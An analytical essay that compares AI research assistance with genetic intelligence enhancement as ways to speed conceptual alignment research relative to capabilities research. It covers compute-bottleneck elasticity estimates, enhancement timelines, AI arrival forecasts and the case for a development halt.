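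Suppose that capabilities researchers spend half their time waiting for compute. AI speeds up 80% of the other half, or 40% of the total, so capabilities research becomes only 1 / (0.6 + 0.04) ≈ 1.56 times as fast, and AI's D rises to 0.88. Enhancement speeds up 45% of the total, for a speedup of 1.29 and a D of 1.41. Enhancement still has the higher D, but by a factor of 1.6. The table repeats the calculation for other waiting times. All the inputs are invented.

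| Share of capabilities research spent waiting for compute | D for AI assistance | D for enhancement | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.38 | 1.00 | 2.6 |
| 25% | 0.63 | 1.20 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 1.41 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 1.12 | 1.61 | 1.4 |

Waiting narrows the gap between enhancement and AI assistance because it reduces the larger speedup more. With these inputs, it cannot close the gap however slow capabilities research becomes, because enhancement makes conceptual research 1.82 times as fast and AI makes it only 1.37 times as fast.

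Waiting time can also determine which field finishes first. In the earlier example, the alignment work needed 8 years at today's pace and a dangerous system was 10 years away, so alignment finished first with any D above 0.8. AI assistance raises D to 0.8 once capabilities researchers spend about 42% of their time waiting. If they spend half their time waiting, the alignment work takes 5.8 years and the dangerous system arrives after 6.4. Someone who expects severe compute bottlenecks therefore has less reason to think alignment needs enhanced researchers.

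### Can more thinking replace compute?

The calculation treats waiting time as fixed, but careful researchers may need fewer experiments because they can rule out bad ideas in advance or learn from small models what others would learn from large ones. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which companies raise the ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. The inputs replace each other fairly easily when σ is above 1, and only work in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers, when it is 0.

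Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research from the wages, staff numbers and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got two contradictory answers. When they counted compute directly, σ was 2.58, which means labour easily replaces compute. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, σ was −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean labour cannot replace experiments at all.

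The two answers come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as one would expect if compute can replace labour. But the largest models grew so fast that a full-scale experiment became more expensive relative to wages. If full-scale experiments are the real input, companies spent a growing share of their money on something whose relative price was rising, which suggests they could not replace it with labour.

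A standard formula shows what is at stake. If compute and labour matter equally at the start, research output is

output = (½ × compute^r + ½ × labour^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) / σ

The table gives the output when labour grows and compute stays fixed. The middle value of σ, 0.7, is an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an argument by the research organisation Epoch AI that even this value is low enough for a software-only intelligence explosion to fizzle out.

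| Increase in labour | Output if σ is 2.58 | Output if σ is 0.7 | Output if σ is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.4 times | unchanged |
| 10 times | 4.6 times | 2.4 times | unchanged |
| 100 times | 35 times | 3.7 times | unchanged |

The value of σ matters much more for AI assistance than for enhancement. A modest increase in thinking, such as enhancement might bring, raises output nearly as much at a σ of 0.7 as at 2.58. The large increases that AI might bring raise output far less at 0.7, because output can then never exceed about 5 times its starting level, however much thinking researchers or AI systems add.

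The data can't show which estimate is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year. They assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-scale experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

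*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also calls the evidence mixed and says the open question is whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to help answer it by publishing what share of their research spending goes to staff, data, compute for experiments and running the AI systems that do research. Running these systems could be a bottleneck for alignment too, since a company short of chips has to decide which researchers get to use its agents.

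The share of work that AI can do will also change. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the share of research tasks that only people can do as shrinking while AI improves, but leaves compute bottlenecks to later work. Suppose AI comes to speed up 90% of capabilities research instead of 80%, and 60% of conceptual alignment research instead of 30%. Without any waiting, D rises only from 0.38 to 0.41, because the share of capabilities research that AI doesn't speed up halves, from 20% to 10%. If capabilities researchers spend half their time waiting, D rises from 0.88 to 1.29. AI would also make conceptual research 2.2 times as fast, more than the 1.82 assumed for enhancement. Enhanced researchers would have to compete with the AI available when they start work, which will presumably be better than today's.

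### How soon could there be enhanced researchers?

Companies have let parents choose among embryos by polygenic score for about five years. In the comments under his *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen calls it almost certain that existing scores could raise IQ near the average by up to 0.8 standard deviations, or 12 points. His goal is an expected IQ of about 175 for the children of any parents who want it.

That would take several rounds of selection or editing, and probably eggs or sperm grown from stem cells (in vitro gametogenesis). *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* lists papers that propose doing these rounds in a laboratory by repeating embryo selection, selection among cells that are forming eggs or sperm, or gene editing. Benson-Tilsen thinks the genetic data are good enough and the cell biology is the main obstacle. He acknowledges that nobody knows how to carry out the whole process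 of gametogenesis, how to keep DNA intact in cells grown in a dish for a long time, or what happens when a polygenic score goes far beyond the natural range.

Some funding is available for this work, but it is scarce. In April 2026, Benson-Tilsen, posting as TsviBT, invited researchers to apply for funding in areas such as chromosome engineering, cell engineering and reproductive epigenetics, which studies how chemical marks on DNA affect reproduction (TsviBT, 2026, *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*).

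The law is another obstacle. A critic commenting on the *FAQ* wrote that most countries prohibit germline modification for intelligence and that professional societies want a ten-year moratorium. Benson-Tilsen replied that these laws mainly concern gene editing and may not cover methods that only select among chromosomes, though he accepts that governments might extend them. In *New cause area*, he guesses that about 45% of the public supports using such technology to prevent disease and about 30% supports using it to raise intelligence.

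Strong genetic enhancement could be technically possible within 5 to 10 years if someone spent roughly $200 million to $1 billion on it, according to a reply in the comments under *HIA and X-risk part 2* that is evidently by Benson-Tilsen. The *FAQ* estimates that the children would then need at least 15 to 20 years to grow up, and a critic of *New cause area* expects 20 to 25 years before an enhanced person could work as a researcher. Together, these figures give 20 to 35 years, so the first enhanced researchers would start work between about 2046 and 2061 if the money were available now. Benson-Tilsen expects parents to adopt the technology slowly at first, so there would be few of these researchers.

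The commenter he was answering guessed about 50 years, but admitted not having looked into it. The difference comes mostly from the commenter's assumption that society will wait until a first generation with small changes has reached adulthood in good health and with measurably higher ability before allowing larger changes in a second. Benson-Tilsen thinks the billions of people already alive provide most of the evidence that such a trial would, because researchers can see which variants go with higher intelligence. Another critic under the *FAQ* answers that combining so many variants could have side effects. If regulators share that concern, the longer estimate is more realistic.

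### Could enhancing adults be faster?

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and adults can consent. A critic adds that researchers would learn much sooner whether a treatment worked. Benson-Tilsen agrees that a method that works in adults would be better, and says he would probably drop his own work to join a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without such a project, he expects the research to take decades.

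His reasons are that feedback would be slow and unreliable. A researcher who treats one volunteer may wait a year for one data point, and practice on intelligence tests can make a treatment look better than it is. Animals are little help, because no measure of animal intelligence carries over well to people. Each attempt to fit ten times as many electrodes into a brain could take several years. Adult brains are also less flexible than children's, and a new ability might take years of use to appear. By contrast, researchers can test most of the cell biology behind the genetic methods quickly, and in animals.

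Enhancement research thus includes much checkable work, on which AI assistance should help. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest on the website of *If Anyone Builds It* that AI built specifically for biotechnology might speed up this research. But AI can't make children grow up faster. If the laboratory work takes 10 years and growing up takes 20, making the laboratory work 10 times as fast shortens the total only from 30 years to 21.

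### Would dangerous AI come first?

Most published AI forecasts concern years well before 2046, though what they predict varies widely. According to *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts that AI could make algorithmic progress ten times as fast in December 2031. In a survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists gave a 20% chance that AI would make AI research three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%.

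The commenter who guessed that enhancement would take 50 years expects general AI in 5 to 20 years and superintelligence 1 to 10 years after that. Benson-Tilsen's faster schedule would produce researchers in time only if superintelligence arrived at the latest of those dates, 30 years from now.

Benson-Tilsen writes that genetic enhancement is "almost totally useless" if general AI arrives within 15 years, but he thinks it unreasonable to be more than 80% confident that it will. He thinks today's systems get most of their ability from copying what people have written, so their rapid progress does not show that researchers have found most of the ideas that general AI needs. A commenter objected that AI systems now discover new theorems and have improved sharply on puzzles meant to test reasoning without preparation. Benson-Tilsen answered that he had never doubted those abilities. They disagree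 about whether such results come from the kind of thinking that general AI would need, which a list of achievements does not establish.

He models the uncertainty with a hazard rate, the chance that general AI arrives in a given year if it has not already arrived. The table shows the chance that enhanced researchers would still have time. He uses rates of 5% and 10%, and the 2% row is an addition.

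| Chance of arrival each year | Median arrival | No arrival within 20 years | No arrival within 35 years | No arrival within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 67% | 49% | 36% |
| 5% | 14 years | 36% | 17% | 8% |
| 10% | 7 years | 12% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

If people found a lasting way to avoid the danger in year 40 instead of year 50, the risk would fall by the chance that general AI arrives between those years. That is about 5 percentage points if the yearly chance of arrival is 5%, and about 1 point if it is 10%. Benson-Tilsen considers even one point very valuable, given what is at stake and how few people work on enhancement. The calculation assumes that enhancement would bring the solution forward by ten years and that the solution would work.

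The yearly chance of general AI arriving may also not be constant. Suppose someone sees a 70% chance that present methods lead to general AI within ten years, but thinks that if they fail, the chance is only 1% a year afterwards. That person gives a 23% chance that general AI will not have arrived after 35 years, which is higher than in the 5% row. Someone can therefore expect general AI fairly soon and still see a use for enhancement.

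The *FAQ* also gives a reason for longer timelines that weakens the case against AI assistance. Benson-Tilsen doubts that AI will greatly speed up the research that matters most for general AI, because that research does not depend on writing code faster. If so, AI assistance speeds up the dangerous kind of capabilities research less than the earlier example assumed. If AI speeds up only 30% of that research, the same share as in conceptual alignment research, D for AI assistance is 1, the same as for enhancement. Enhancement would still speed up conceptual research more, by 1.82 times compared with 1.37, but it would no longer favour alignment more than AI assistance does.

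The claim that enhancement has a much higher D is therefore strongest in scenarios where AI could make capabilities research several times as fast. Without government intervention, enhanced researchers are also most likely to arrive too late in those scenarios. Stopping AI developers from using the speedup is one way to get both the advantage and the time to use it.

### The need for a halt

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that enhancement is not a plan that can run alongside AI development. They doubt that even people well beyond Einstein's level could solve alignment quickly during an arms race. They hope that many enhanced researchers would have years or decades to work on the problem, and want governments to shut down frontier AI development first. They present enhancement as the most promising of several things to try during the halt, and say that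 people who reject it can still support the halt.

Carlsmith similarly worries that enhanced human labour would probably take so long to develop that AI developers would have to hold back in the meantime. He discusses it as an option for people who doubt that anyone can build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher. He adds that anyone who thinks even a trustworthy AI researcher could not solve alignment has to explain why enhanced humans would do better.

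The length of halt needed depends on how much conceptual work remains. The table is based on the assumptions that enhanced researchers start work after 25 years and make the field 1.82 times as fast from then on, that AI assistance makes the field 1.37 times as fast from today, and that the two speedups multiply.

| Work needed at today's pace | With AI assistance only | With enhancement only | With both |
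|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 5.8 years | 8 years | 5.8 years |
| 50 years | 36 years | 39 years | 31 years |
| 100 years | 73 years | 66 years | 51 years |

If the work needs 8 years, ordinary researchers finish it at about the time the first enhanced children are born. Enhancement alone beats AI assistance alone only if the work needs more than about 62 years, because AI assistance, though weaker, can start now. The speedup of 1.82 may be far below the very large gains that Benson-Tilsen and Yudkowsky have in mind. If ordinary researchers could never do the work, as some supporters believe, no halt would be long enough without enhancement.

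Some dangerous research would also continue despite a halt, because exploratory research is hard to police. If a ban lowered the yearly chance of dangerous AI from 5% to 1%, the chance of getting through 35 years without it would rise from 17% to 70%. That would still leave a 30% chance that dangerous AI comes first.

Benson-Tilsen regards a pause in AI development as a top priority, but says it only delays the problem unless people use it to make progress on a lasting solution. On his reasoning, if enhancement is that solution, having it a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year. He also thinks that, even before any enhanced child grows up, a credible enhancement programme might weaken the motive for building general AI by offering another route to the same benefits. He expects this effect to be small, since many people in the field also want money or status.

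Some measures could favour alignment sooner and without a halt. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* proposes that companies use each new model for a month of safety research before using it to improve capabilities, and commit a fixed share of their compute to automated safety research. A month is short compared with the years of work in these examples, but companies could start with their next model.
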